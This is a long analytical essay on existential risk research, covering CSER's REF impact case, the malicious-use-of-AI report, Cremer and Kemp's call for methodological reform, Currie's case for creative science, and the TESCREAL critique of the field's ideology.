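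CSER has also used "red teams", whose members try to think of ways things could go wrong, for instance by playing the part of an attacker. This makes a workshop less likely to consider only the scenarios that everyone already had in mind.

Such procedures can stop one outspoken participant from dominating a discussion, but they can't supply missing data. The result also depends on whom the organisers invite, since a group that already fears some danger will probably produce a high estimate of it, however carefully they discuss it.

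Another method comes from medicine, where researchers use systematic reviews to find and assess all the studies on a question. CSER researchers began a similar review of work on existential risk, and in the first ten months 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts. The team also trained software to do part of the sorting. Scientists from other fields would find this procedure familiar, which supports the builders' claim that they follow ordinary academic rules.

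Gieryn argued in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* that science gains much of its credibility after its claims leave the laboratory, when people in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms have to decide whom to believe. CSER took its claims to Parliament and AI companies, among others, and Cambridge then asked the national assessors to judge the results.

### Cambridge's impact case study

In the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), 157 British universities and colleges submitted work in 34 subjects. According to RAND Europe's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (2023), a panel of experts assessed each subject under the guidance of four main panels. Publication quality counted for 60% of the result, impact for 25% and the research environment for 15%. The University of Northampton's *REF2021 Research Impact* explains that the panels judged impact by its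 reach and significance, or roughly how widely people felt the effect and how much difference it made.

In an impact case study, which is a few pages long, a university describes the effects its research has had outside academia, lists up to about six publications behind them, and names sources that can corroborate its claims. The publications must meet a minimum standard of quality. Assessment results help decide how much public research money a university gets, so these documents are advocacy as well as evidence.

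Cambridge submitted its REF entry, "Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy", under Philosophy. In the opening lines, Cambridge credits CSER's "research and lobbying activity" with making governments and AI businesses give more attention to existential risk. It left out the word "lobbying" on its public website. Lobbying for a good cause is not improper, but the REF is meant to reward the effects of research. If scholars publish a recommendation and then spend a year pressing it on politicians, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the research.

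Some of the claims are about building the field. By the time of the assessment, CSER had organised two international conferences and more than 35 expert workshops, which brought academics together with officials, think tanks and technologists. Newer organisations also asked its staff for advice. The Global Challenges Foundation, for example, commissioned two reports from CSER in 2019 on what drives catastrophic risks and how the world governs them. The commission is fairly good evidence of standing, because the foundation could have chosen another organisation.

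The most concrete claim is that CSER's research led to a new group in Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a PhD student affiliated with CSER, and her co-authors recommended in the journal *Futures* that Parliament should have an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. Such groups are informal bodies for members of both Houses who share an interest, and they have no power to make law. CSER researchers then set up the group with MPs and peers from across the parties, and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group held five events on technological risks, at which several CSER researchers spoke, and in late 2019 it opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. Its coordinator wrote that it would not exist without CSER's research.

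That is surely true. But CSER researchers had supervised the paper, one of them had edited the journal issue in which it appeared, and CSER then helped create the group that the paper recommended. This shows that they can get things done in Westminster. The group would be better evidence of academic credibility if politicians with no connection to CSER had read the paper and set up the group themselves.

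The draft Future Generations Bill is stronger evidence, because its sponsor came from outside. Lord Bird, a founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, became a co-chair of the parliamentary group in February 2019 and visited CSER the following month to discuss a campaign. CSER researchers advised on the drafting, and the bill includes some recommendations from the *Futures* paper. Bird confirmed that without the centre's work his campaign would not have started and the draft would not exist. He already had a reputation and could have taken advice elsewhere. A draft bill is not a law, though, and Cambridge did not claim that Parliament had passed it.

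Other claims have weaker evidence. Cambridge says that CSER had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, but the supporting document is a copy of the advice that CSER submitted. It shows what CSER recommended, but not whether the Commission changed anything as a result.

Perhaps the most far-reaching claim is about the Vatican. Dasgupta co-organised a workshop there in May 2014 and afterwards urged Pope Francis to talk about climate change. A later Vatican report, with Dasgupta as one of its main authors, partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*. This is a surprising claim for a philosophy submission, because Dasgupta is an economist and CSER had barely begun to hire in May 2014. Yet Cambridge says that research by CSER's philosophers made all the effects in the case study possible.

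### The report on malicious uses of AI

In 2018 CSER and FHI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with co-authors from other organisations. It grew out of a workshop the two centres organised together, and Cambridge presents the report as a product of structured expert elicitation. The report surveys how people might use AI to attack computer systems, cause physical harm or spread propaganda, and proposes ways to reduce these dangers. One proposal is that AI researchers take more care over what they publish, and sometimes assess the risks first.

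A House of Lords committee on AI cited the paper in a report, as did a group led by two American government departments. Both citations are in footnotes, so they are weak evidence of how closely anyone checked the argument. The workshops that followed are better evidence. They covered how false information threatens a society's ability to make decisions, and CSER ran them with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the defence ministry's science laboratory. Both organisations employ people who can judge technical work, and they thought the subject worth their time.

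Cambridge also says that all the publications listed in the case study had been peer reviewed. But for the malicious-use report it cites only a preprint server, where authors can post papers that no journal has refereed. Other experts may well have reviewed the report outside a journal, and its many authors must have read one another's drafts. Still, the case study does not explain what the peer review consisted of, although the builders' argument relies heavily on it.

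In early 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but released it in stages, holding back the full version for fear of misuse. Cambridge says that this was in line with CSER's recommendation, and that the decision started a wide debate about what AI researchers should publish. CSER researchers later worked on more detailed guidance with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and other organisations.

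The timing and the reasoning both fit the case study's account. However, OpenAI staff helped write the report, so the company was partly following its own employees' advice. The supporting statement comes from the Partnership on AI, not OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders may have been inclined to be cautious anyway and found the report a good public justification. If so, the report had some influence, but less than the case study suggests.

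### Who vouched for CSER, and how the panel graded it

Six of the twelve items of supporting evidence Cambridge listed are testimonials. They come from the president of the Future of Life Institute, the vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the coordinator and a co-chair of the parliamentary group, a professor of international relations in Finland, and a programme lead at the Partnership on AI. Most of these people or their organisations had worked with CSER. Jaan Tallinn co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute.

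Testimonials belong in such a document because when a minister or campaigner changes course after a private conversation, that person may be the only witness. But universities choose whom to ask, and they have no reason to ask the people who read CSER's advice and ignored it.

According to REF's *Results and submissions*, 66.7% of the impact in Cambridge's Philosophy submission earned four stars, the highest grade, while 16.6% earned three stars and 16.7% two. The submission contained six case studies, so these percentages correspond to four, one and one case studies respectively. University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021* confirms that four of the six received the top grade but does not name them. The REF does not publish grades for single case studies. Birmingham City University's *How to interpret our results* explains that the REF publishes the share of each submission that reached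 each grade.

So nobody outside the process can say whether the existential risk case got four stars, three or two. Even two stars would mean that the panel thought the impact considerable. The submission as a whole did well compared with Oxford's, for which the corresponding four-star figure was 43.8%, although Liverpool and Manchester both reached 75%. It also looks better than Cambridge's result in 2014, when REF assessors gave three stars to all of the philosophy faculty's impact. But the faculty submitted alone that year, with about a quarter as many staff as the joint submission of 2021, so the comparison doesn't show that CSER raised the grade.

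The panel members count as outside assessors to some extent, since their job was to judge Cambridge's claims. But they mainly assessed how much CSER had changed the world outside universities. A panel could give the highest grade for that without having an opinion on whether AI is likely to end humanity.

### Whether influence is a sign of good research

Critics can therefore accept that the field has all of this influence and still deny that it makes the field's claims more likely to be true. Frickel's account of science gives them some support. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), he says it is largely a mistake to think that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks a good idea is necessary but not enough, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and organise support. One of his examples of a successful movement is climate change denial, which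 blocked policies to cut emissions in the United States even though the evidence was against it.

The field's builders can reply that they have done more than gather allies, because their work has many times passed the usual academic tests of peer review and use by other experts. There is no obviously better test for claims about an event that has never happened. Historians who ask whether a war was avoidable can't rerun the past, and they too rely on other scholars to find the weak points in an argument. Anyone who accepts these tests in history but rejects them in existential risk research needs to explain why.

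This seems a fair reply, but its strength depends on who the reviewers and users are. In a small field, referees are likely to know the authors and share their assumptions. Use by other disciplines is the better test, and the amount of such use varies by subject. Conservation scientists and defence researchers have worked with CSER on how to anticipate threats, so its methods in that area have had some outside testing. But their cooperation doesn't make Rees's even odds on civilisation surviving the century more reliable, or show whether the arguments about AI and extinction are sound. Philosophers outside the centres have had to examine those arguments separately.

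The builders can also point to criticism from within the field. One of the six papers that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published around the end of 2019 reviewed the methods used to estimate the likelihood of existential disasters. The paper concluded that people in the field still often relied on estimates from badly applied methods, although better ones existed, and it called for more critical use of numbers. People who wanted only to promote a movement would have had little reason to publish that. But if the paper was right, peer review had not yet stopped the field from using weak estimates.

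## The view that the field must change its methods

Reformers inside the field want to fix more than its weak estimates. They accept its subject, unlike critics who reject its whole framework, but object to the way many of their colleagues have studied it.

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp make the fullest case for reform. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", existential risk research that rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the claim that, in at least some situations, people ought to do what they expect to be best for the far future, even if something else would do more for people alive now. Cremer and Kemp credit this approach with founding the field but think the field should no longer rely on it.

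The argument is roughly that the usual definitions of existential risk contain disputed moral views, that only a small and unrepresentative group holds those views, and that the group's methods lag behind those of people who study disasters for a living. Proponents conclude that governments that take the group's advice could make a catastrophe more likely. Someone can accept only part of this argument. A committed transhumanist, for instance, could reject the moral criticism but agree that the methods are poor.

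### Whose idea of a good future

In 2013 Bostrom refined his definition of existential risk and added a list of ways humanity could fail. One way is to never reach "technological maturity", roughly the most control over nature and the highest economic productivity any civilisation could achieve. Cremer and Kemp ask readers to imagine people living sustainably and as equals for the next billion years, but without major new technology. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war.

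Two outcomes can belong in one category without being equally bad, but a total utilitarian would see surprisingly little difference between these two. If ten billion people lived on Earth each century for a billion years, the total would be 10¹⁷ people. That is a millionth of the 10²³ who, on Bostrom's figures, could live in our supercluster in a single century. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this way of comparing futures strange.

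Later definitions avoid naming a goal. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He proposes that humanity reduce the risks to a very low level, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential consists of. They concede that a large asteroid would threaten almost anything anyone might want, but other cases depend on one's values. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality may not see a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, and a transhumanist may fear a slowdown in technology that others would welcome as a precaution.

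They prefer Bostrom's definition to Ord's in one respect. Bostrom states his transhumanist values, so readers who don't share them know what to reject. Neutral wording can hide the same values, sometimes even from the researcher who uses it, and it can also mislead the public. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, although the estimate also includes futures in which people survive.

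Limited evidence suggests that these values are unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only part of that family. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. But nobody has asked a representative sample of humanity about transhumanism, and philosophers don't agree on a moral theory, so any single theory would be a minority view among them.

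Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they worry that researchers who can't be sure which moral theory is right might rely on a single theory when they advise governments about everyone's future. They reject the excuse that scholars are only exploring ideas, because people in the field seek influence and have gained it, as when Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations. They also point to the field's dependence on rich donors.

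### A volcano analysed in two ways

A hazard is an event or process that could do damage. Cremer and Kemp say that techno-utopian researchers usually take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Disaster researchers treat the hazard as only one of four things that determine a risk. The others are exposure (who or what is in harm's way), vulnerability (how easily the hazard can hurt them) and response (what people do about the danger, which may help or make things worse).

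Volcanoes show what difference this makes. An analyst who looks for a single cause of catastrophe will start with eruptions that score 7 or 8 on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs up to 8. These can throw so much sulphur into the upper atmosphere that the world cools and harvests fail. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia scored 7 and brought frosts across the northern hemisphere and crop failures in Europe. The analyst then needs to know how often such eruptions happen and how many people would starve. This approach excludes smaller eruptions from the start because they can't cool the planet enough.

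Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, instead asked what lies near the volcano. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland scored only 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, but winds carried its ash towards Europe, and the closure of European airspace cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was a hundred times larger but cost about $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 prices. Most of the damage from the Icelandic eruption came from the authorities' decision to ground aircraft. They may well have been right, but an analyst who looked only at the size of the eruption would not have expected it to be the costliest on record.

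Mani and colleagues went on to identify seven "pinch points", where important infrastructure is concentrated within reach of volcanoes that could have moderate eruptions. One is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. An eruption there could set off underwater landslides, among other hazards. At least 17 submarine cables and a major shipping route are exposed, and the region is vulnerable because so much of its communication depends on cables that share this passage. In 2006, an earthquake caused similar landslides that cut nine cables, and Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity. Eleven ships needed 49 days to repair the damage.

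The second analysis therefore covers dangers that the first leaves out, and it includes more ways to prepare. Nobody can prevent a huge eruption, but companies can lay cables along different routes, and governments can plan for port and airspace closures.

It is less clear that these dangers belong in a field about the end of humanity. The largest loss Mani and colleagues cite is from a modelled eruption of Mount Rainier, in the north-western United States, which might cost the world up to $7.63 trillion in output over five years. That is below Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, and the stricter thresholds count deaths rather than money. The size of an eruption also still matters. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how well different regions might withstand global catastrophes, treats the volume of erupted magma as a major influence on the direct damage, and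 the location of large eruptions as equally important.

Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a hazard adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world when it strikes. They would say it is a mistake to ask whether any one hazard could kill everyone. Their question is better, though a moderate eruption may add hardly anything to the overall chance.

The distinction also helps clarify a dispute that Sundaram and Mani describe. Ord put the risk from volcanoes this century at 1 in 10,000. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the risk of an eruption that could threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6, and argued that low figures like Ord's draw money away from preparing for one. But Ord estimated the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential, while Cassidy and Mani seem to have estimated the chance of the eruption itself. The gap between the two chances depends on exposure,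 vulnerability and response.

### How advice could do harm

Cremer and Kemp think that researchers concentrate on hazards partly because they assume nobody can stop a technology. Bostrom has conjectured that, unless technological development stops completely, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Researchers who believe this tend to recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp ask why such fine adjustments would be easier than a ban. The United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, but a 1976 treaty prohibited weather modification as a weapon, and research on it seems to have declined. So governments can sometimes give up a technology that might be useful in war, though a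 ban on advanced AI might still fail because many companies expect to profit from AI.

"Response risk" is the risk that measures against a danger will themselves do harm. Cremer and Kemp's first worry is that researchers who fear a technology may still recommend building it. Ord thinks AI is the largest source of existential risk this century and accepts that slowing its development could help. Yet Cremer and Kemp say he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium or public control over whether anyone builds it.

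They also worry about what they call the "Stomp Reflex", governments' habit of using a crisis to tighten their own authority. In the United States, the threat of sudden nuclear war helped to justify giving the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and it brought new levels of military secrecy. They cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. They argue that a government that can justify such powers by citing a war or a flood could justify far more by citing human extinction.

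"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which Bostrom published in 2019, gave them an example. He considered inventions that would by default destroy civilisation, such as a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. He suggested that preventing this might take constant surveillance of everyone in the world, and imagined "freedom tags" fitted with cameras and microphones. The paper repeated the point about surveillance in a box of policy implications.

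Bostrom described what it might take to survive if such an invention appeared, and he did not claim that one will. Cremer and Kemp fear that a ruler who wants surveillance could quote the recommendation and leave out the condition. The fear is reasonable, but their historical examples come from nuclear weapons, terrorism and natural disasters, not from any government that acted on existential risk research.

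Their own preference for stopping dangerous technologies also carries a response risk, because people might lose protection they need. They reply that humanity could develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing everything else. That may be true, but it is rather close to the selective development of technology that they criticise.

### The four remedies

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of risk from its ethics. Researchers can study how likely a catastrophe is without deciding how bad extinction would be or what sort of society is best. They also propose that researchers openly state the moral and factual assumptions in their work and learn from climate science and disaster research.

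Cremer and Kemp consider their fourth proposal the most important. It is to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and to let ordinary citizens judge the field's recommendations, for example in citizens' assemblies. They cite models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which suggest that a varied group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group of individually better ones. It is uncertain how well this applies to an assembly discussing superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp also expect citizens to restrain the field, since a varied group would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a future in space, whereas a strict calculation of expected value could favour the sacrifice.

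A researcher could adopt the first three remedies without anyone's permission. The fourth depends on governments and funders, who would have to set up the assemblies and then listen to them.

### Currie's case for creativity

The reformers want different changes. Cremer and Kemp want less speculation and more methods that other researchers could repeat. Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018), worried that ordinary science is too cautious for this subject.

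Currie compared "cold" searches, in which researchers work methodically through the possibilities close to what they already believe, with "hot" searches, in which they leap to distant ones. For more than a century, for example, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into a bird-hipped and a lizard-hipped branch, and fitted new fossils into one or the other. In 2017 a new analysis produced a different family tree, and critics failed to re-establish the old one. Researchers could then take seriously ideas about early dinosaurs that they would previously have ruled out.

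He thinks that scientists' careers push them towards cold searches. Referees decide who gets published and funded, and they tend to favour familiar work. Funders want to know in advance what a project will find. A laboratory head who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of junior staff. Only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, according to a 2017 editorial in *Nature* that he quotes, so few of them are in a position to take risks. Work that crosses disciplines often ends up in less prestigious journals.

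Currie argues that these incentives don't suit existential risk, though they may suit many other subjects. Many of the events are unprecedented, so researchers can't build a model from earlier cases. He also calls the systems involved "wild", because their parts affect one another and outside shocks disturb them. An extreme solar flare, for example, could disable satellites and temporarily strip away the ozone layer, but the harm would depend on how trade, transport, health care and politics then broke down together. Researchers may not know which dangers to look for. Currie wants funders and universities to fit their incentives to the problem, and calls a science with such incentives "well-adapted".

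The view that the field must change its methods conflicts with the field's efforts to look like conventional science. The people building the field cite peer review as evidence of their standing, while Currie lists it first in his table of things that make science conservative. The University of Cambridge nevertheless included his paper among the peer-reviewed publications in its impact case study. That isn't dishonest, but CSER can't easily claim both that peer review shows its work is sound and that peer review discourages the kind of work it most needs.

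The conflict is less severe than it looks, because Currie distinguishes a creative community from creative individuals. A community of cautious researchers can explore a wide range of ideas if its members start from very different places. A volcanologist, a historian of famine and an expert on shipping could each use the accepted methods of their own discipline and together find something that none of them would have found alone. Cremer and Kemp want the same thing when they ask for more disciplines. It remains difficult to choose which ideas to take seriously before anyone can test them. Currie would accept more of these ideas than Cremer and Kemp, who suggest that an idea should first pass some test of plausibility.

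### How far the field has moved

Much of the 2025 review by Sundaram and Mani reads as if the reformers had won. They define existential risks as hazards that could, directly or indirectly, cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The definition does not mention posthumanity or lost potential. It still assumes that the permanent loss of organised society would be about as serious as extinction, but many more people would accept that value judgement than would accept Bostrom's.

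They list the common methods of the third wave as horizon-scanning (a search for early signs of new threats), expert elicitation, scenario exercises and the assessment of whole systems. People who plan for asteroid impacts already use scenarios often. NASA and the American emergency agency FEMA rehearse an impact to find out where the response would fail. These exercises, and others at international conferences, exposed a need for better coordination between countries. This helped lead to the International Asteroid Warning Network, which space agencies and other bodies formed after UN recommendations in 2013. In late 2024 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 appeared to have more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, which was the network's threshold for acting. Its members shared information with governments and arranged more observations, and by April 2025 they had ruled out a collision.

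Researchers have also developed theories of how a danger spreads. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas started from the standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by vulnerability. They pointed out that an existential risk could come from extreme vulnerability as well as extreme hazard. A fairly ordinary shock might do enormous damage to a civilisation that had become fragile enough.

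In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues, several of them from CSER, added the terms "amplification" and "latent risk". Amplification occurs when a system makes a shock worse, and a latent risk becomes active only after something else has changed. For example, a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might look fairly safe while it ran. But if a nuclear war stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive very quickly.

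Writers who review the hazards one by one have adopted some of this thinking. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that many of the hazards are unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own, but could trigger one another or strike together. For example, the asteroid that helped end the age of the dinosaurs hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India.

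Institutions have at least declared their support. Researchers who attended a workshop of FHI and CSER in May 2023 later issued the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which calls for a diversity of methods and perspectives and admits that the field has not yet achieved it. GCRI also published a statement in favour of pluralism. Such statements are easy to make, but FHI's participation in the workshop is notable because the techno-utopian approach developed there.

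The change in the research is harder to measure. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 and only 24 of the paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas, though the comparison is unfair because that paper was then three years old. In 2025 Sundaram and Mani called its approach influential, but their two examples are a climate paper led by Kemp and the volcano paper by Mani and colleagues. Both papers, like Sundaram and Mani's review, have authors who have worked at CSER. This shows that one centre has changed its methods and that the UN disaster office was interested in the result, but not that the whole field has changed. Governments still mostly manage these dangers one hazard at a time, and Sundaram and Mani admit that risks that spread through whole systems are harder to manage.

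### What defenders of the older approach can reply

Defenders of the older approach can say that it found neglected dangers first. People who listed things that could kill everyone began to worry about AI and engineered diseases when few others did. This answers the complaint about methods, because a crude method that draws attention to the right problem early may be worth more than a refined one that does so later. Cremer and Kemp partly agree, since they credit the approach with drawing attention to extinction. But a list is much less useful to a government deciding what to do next, so the approach's early success is a weaker reason to keep using it.

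AI raises a harder problem for the reformers. Mani and colleagues could learn from the cables that broke in 2006 and the flights that stopped in 2010, but no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. Bostrom has argued that humanity's long survival is little comfort against new kinds of danger, because people have no record of surviving them. This is a good answer to Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field often puts speculative risks ahead of those with more data. A field that always favoured the better-documented danger would turn to each new one too late. Researchers still need not treat AI as a single hazard. They can study which power grids or hospitals depend on AI systems and what would happen if those systems failed. This kind of analysis would be less reliable if an AI system, unlike a volcano, could look for weak points and exploit them.

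The proposal to let citizens judge the field's advice depends on how well people judge remote risks. Currie draws on J. B. Wiener's idea of a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect a danger because it is rare. They may also feel less concern as the number of possible victims grows. If so, citizens might be a poor check on bad advice, and experts might have reason to hold moral views about extinction that most people don't share. Cremer and Kemp answer that surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and that people often become more concerned after discussing a subject properly. But both dangers are familiar, so the surveys are weak evidence of how people would judge dangers most of them have never considered. Cremer and Kemp also note that many commentators think the public is too afraid of nuclear power and genetically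 modified crops. That suggests people can worry too much as well as too little, which is a reason to brief an assembly well before asking for its opinion.

Pluralism may also make it harder to set priorities. If every weakness in the world's food, energy and political systems can contribute to extinction, a funder with a limited budget has no obvious way to decide which to leave out. This objection applies to both the broader method and the remedy of greater diversity. Cremer and Kemp ask how much something adds to the overall chance of extinction, which would in principle allow a ranking, but they don't explain how to produce estimates that deserve more trust than Ord's. In the meantime, a funder could reasonably prefer measures that help in many different disasters, such as food reserves.

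None of these replies answers the complaint about definitions. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost everyone would count human extinction as a disaster, so a defender could argue that research on extinction need not wait for agreement about anything else. But that argument would not extend to the wider category of existential risk, which on Bostrom's definition includes some futures that many people would be glad to live in.

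## The view that the field carries an ideology

Cremer and Kemp think the study of existential risk could continue without its founders' values. Other critics doubt this, arguing that those values are part of the field's basic ideas, such as "humanity", "intelligence" and "potential", so that even careful research with those ideas serves an ideology. Most of these critics are philosophers, literary scholars and scholars of religion, though one of the best known is a computer scientist.

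### A family tree that begins with eugenics

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems and founded DAIR, an independent research institute. She and Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They wanted to explain why so many technology companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that could do almost any mental work a person can.

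TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement and gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect a sufficiently clever AI system to improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence. Modern cosmists hope to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to make better decisions by reasoning better.

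In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion between Gebru and Torres, Torres explained that the acronym began as a way to save space, because listing each person's links to the seven ideologies had made the paper unmanageable. Bostrom alone had links to most of them. He had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

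Torres describes two forms of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Early eugenicists tried to make traits they admired more common over the generations by controlling who had children. After genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, others hoped to alter people directly. The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics with transhumanism, because he popularised the latter word in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959.

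*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, DAIR, argues that the moral outlook behind much of the drive for AGI comes from twentieth-century eugenics. It claims that racism, ableism and similar attitudes therefore remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm their systems do.

Some of the evidence comes from the founding texts. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the ways humanity might fail, though he thought the process too slow to matter. The South African news outlet Vrye Weekblad (2024) reports that a contributor to an early book on AGI edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel quoted the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. She holds that a single, highly heritable factor underlies all mental abilities, and she later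 made claims about IQ differences between racial groups. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is also known for claims about race and IQ. Critics also point to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996.

This is good evidence that transhumanism has roots in eugenics and that some prominent people in these circles have held ugly views. It is weaker evidence that such views are widespread, because a collection of bad examples doesn't show how common they are. Measuring that would require comparing people who work on AGI or existential risk with, say, other computer scientists or philosophers. Even if such views were more common in the first group, its intellectual ancestry would be only one possible explanation, since these fields recruit heavily from a narrow section of society.

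The word "eugenics" also covers very different practices. In the twentieth century, governments sterilised people against their will. Most modern transhumanists want adults to decide for themselves whether to use a technology, and parents to decide for their children. Torres accepts that this "liberal" eugenics differs in principle but expects it to restrict freedom in practice, presumably because people who refused to enhance themselves or their children would fall behind. This is a reasonable worry about genetic enhancement, but it has little bearing on whether an engineered virus or an AI system could kill everyone.

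### When an idea's origin matters

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also devised the statistical measure of correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson developed it. Their politics don't make the measure wrong. Medical researchers of every political opinion use it, because anyone can check the algebra. By the same reasoning, a transhumanist could be the first to notice a real danger.

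But the origin of an idea matters if part of it remains in a definition. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, and it is hard to see why anyone would do so without similar hopes for technology. If we set aside the value the founders placed on becoming posthuman, a war that killed everyone would still be a catastrophe, but the billion peaceful years that Cremer and Kemp imagined would not.

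The same test applies to the idea of intelligence. Gottfredson's theory is about differences in intelligence between people and how far they inherit them. A researcher who worries that an AI system might break into power grids can describe the danger by listing what the system can do, without assuming that intelligence is one quantity or that anyone inherits it. Gottfredson's theory would matter more if someone claimed that a system with a high enough score on one scale must be good at everything.

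Origins also matter when people have to take a claim on trust. People can use correlation without trusting Galton, but an estimate of the chance of human extinction rests largely on the judgement of whoever makes it. If ten forecasters all learned the subject from the same book and the same friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their conclusions separately. The overlapping offices, conferences and careers that Gebru and Torres describe are therefore relevant, though they don't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

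Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, finds some value in the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* compares Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research because he expects it to end in human extinction, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Despite this disagreement, both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. A medieval peasant who heard American Democrats and Republicans argue might similarly notice how much they agree on. Truthdig noted that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while.

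Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. The futurist David Wood makes a similar point in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, where he says that, in his experience, arguments about the distant future have little effect on what technologists in Silicon Valley do from day to day.

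Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing a set of ideas that drives an industry, and that people can work for the industry without knowing where the ideas came from. Globaia's simplified guide to their paper includes this caveat. The caveat answers Brennan's counterexamples, but it also limits what the genealogy can show about the centres. A volcanologist at CSER who wants cables to follow safer routes may have no connection with any of the seven movements beyond her employer's name. Someone who thinks her work is ideological would have to point to an assumption in the work itself.

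### Whose extinction counts

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Schuster and Woods look for such assumptions in Bostrom's writing. They teach in English departments in Canada and examine his essays closely, including their style. They ask what Bostrom leaves out when he takes the survival of humanity as a whole as his standard, but they do not deny that the dangers are serious.

*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter, identifies genocide as the first omission. It points out that Bostrom classes the destruction of a people as "local" because the rest of humanity survives. His example is the annihilation of several Native American nations. He also calls the worst wars and epidemics "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In a later essay, he remarked that the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on its graph of world population.

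Schuster and Woods reply that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition of an existential catastrophe. They argue that people who commit genocide try to remove certain ways of being human for ever and impose new rules on the survivors. They draw on Hannah Arendt, who argued that totalitarian governments used concentration camps to try to change human nature. If such a project permanently limits what humanity can become, it curtails humanity's potential, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

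Taken literally, this seems to go too far. The murder of a people is an irreparable loss to humanity, but Bostrom's phrase "drastically curtail" refers to how much of the whole future disappears. If "existential risk" covered every genocide, researchers would need another term for the death of everyone. A doctor who classes an injury as "not fatal" doesn't mean that it isn't terrible, and Bostrom can say the same about his categories.

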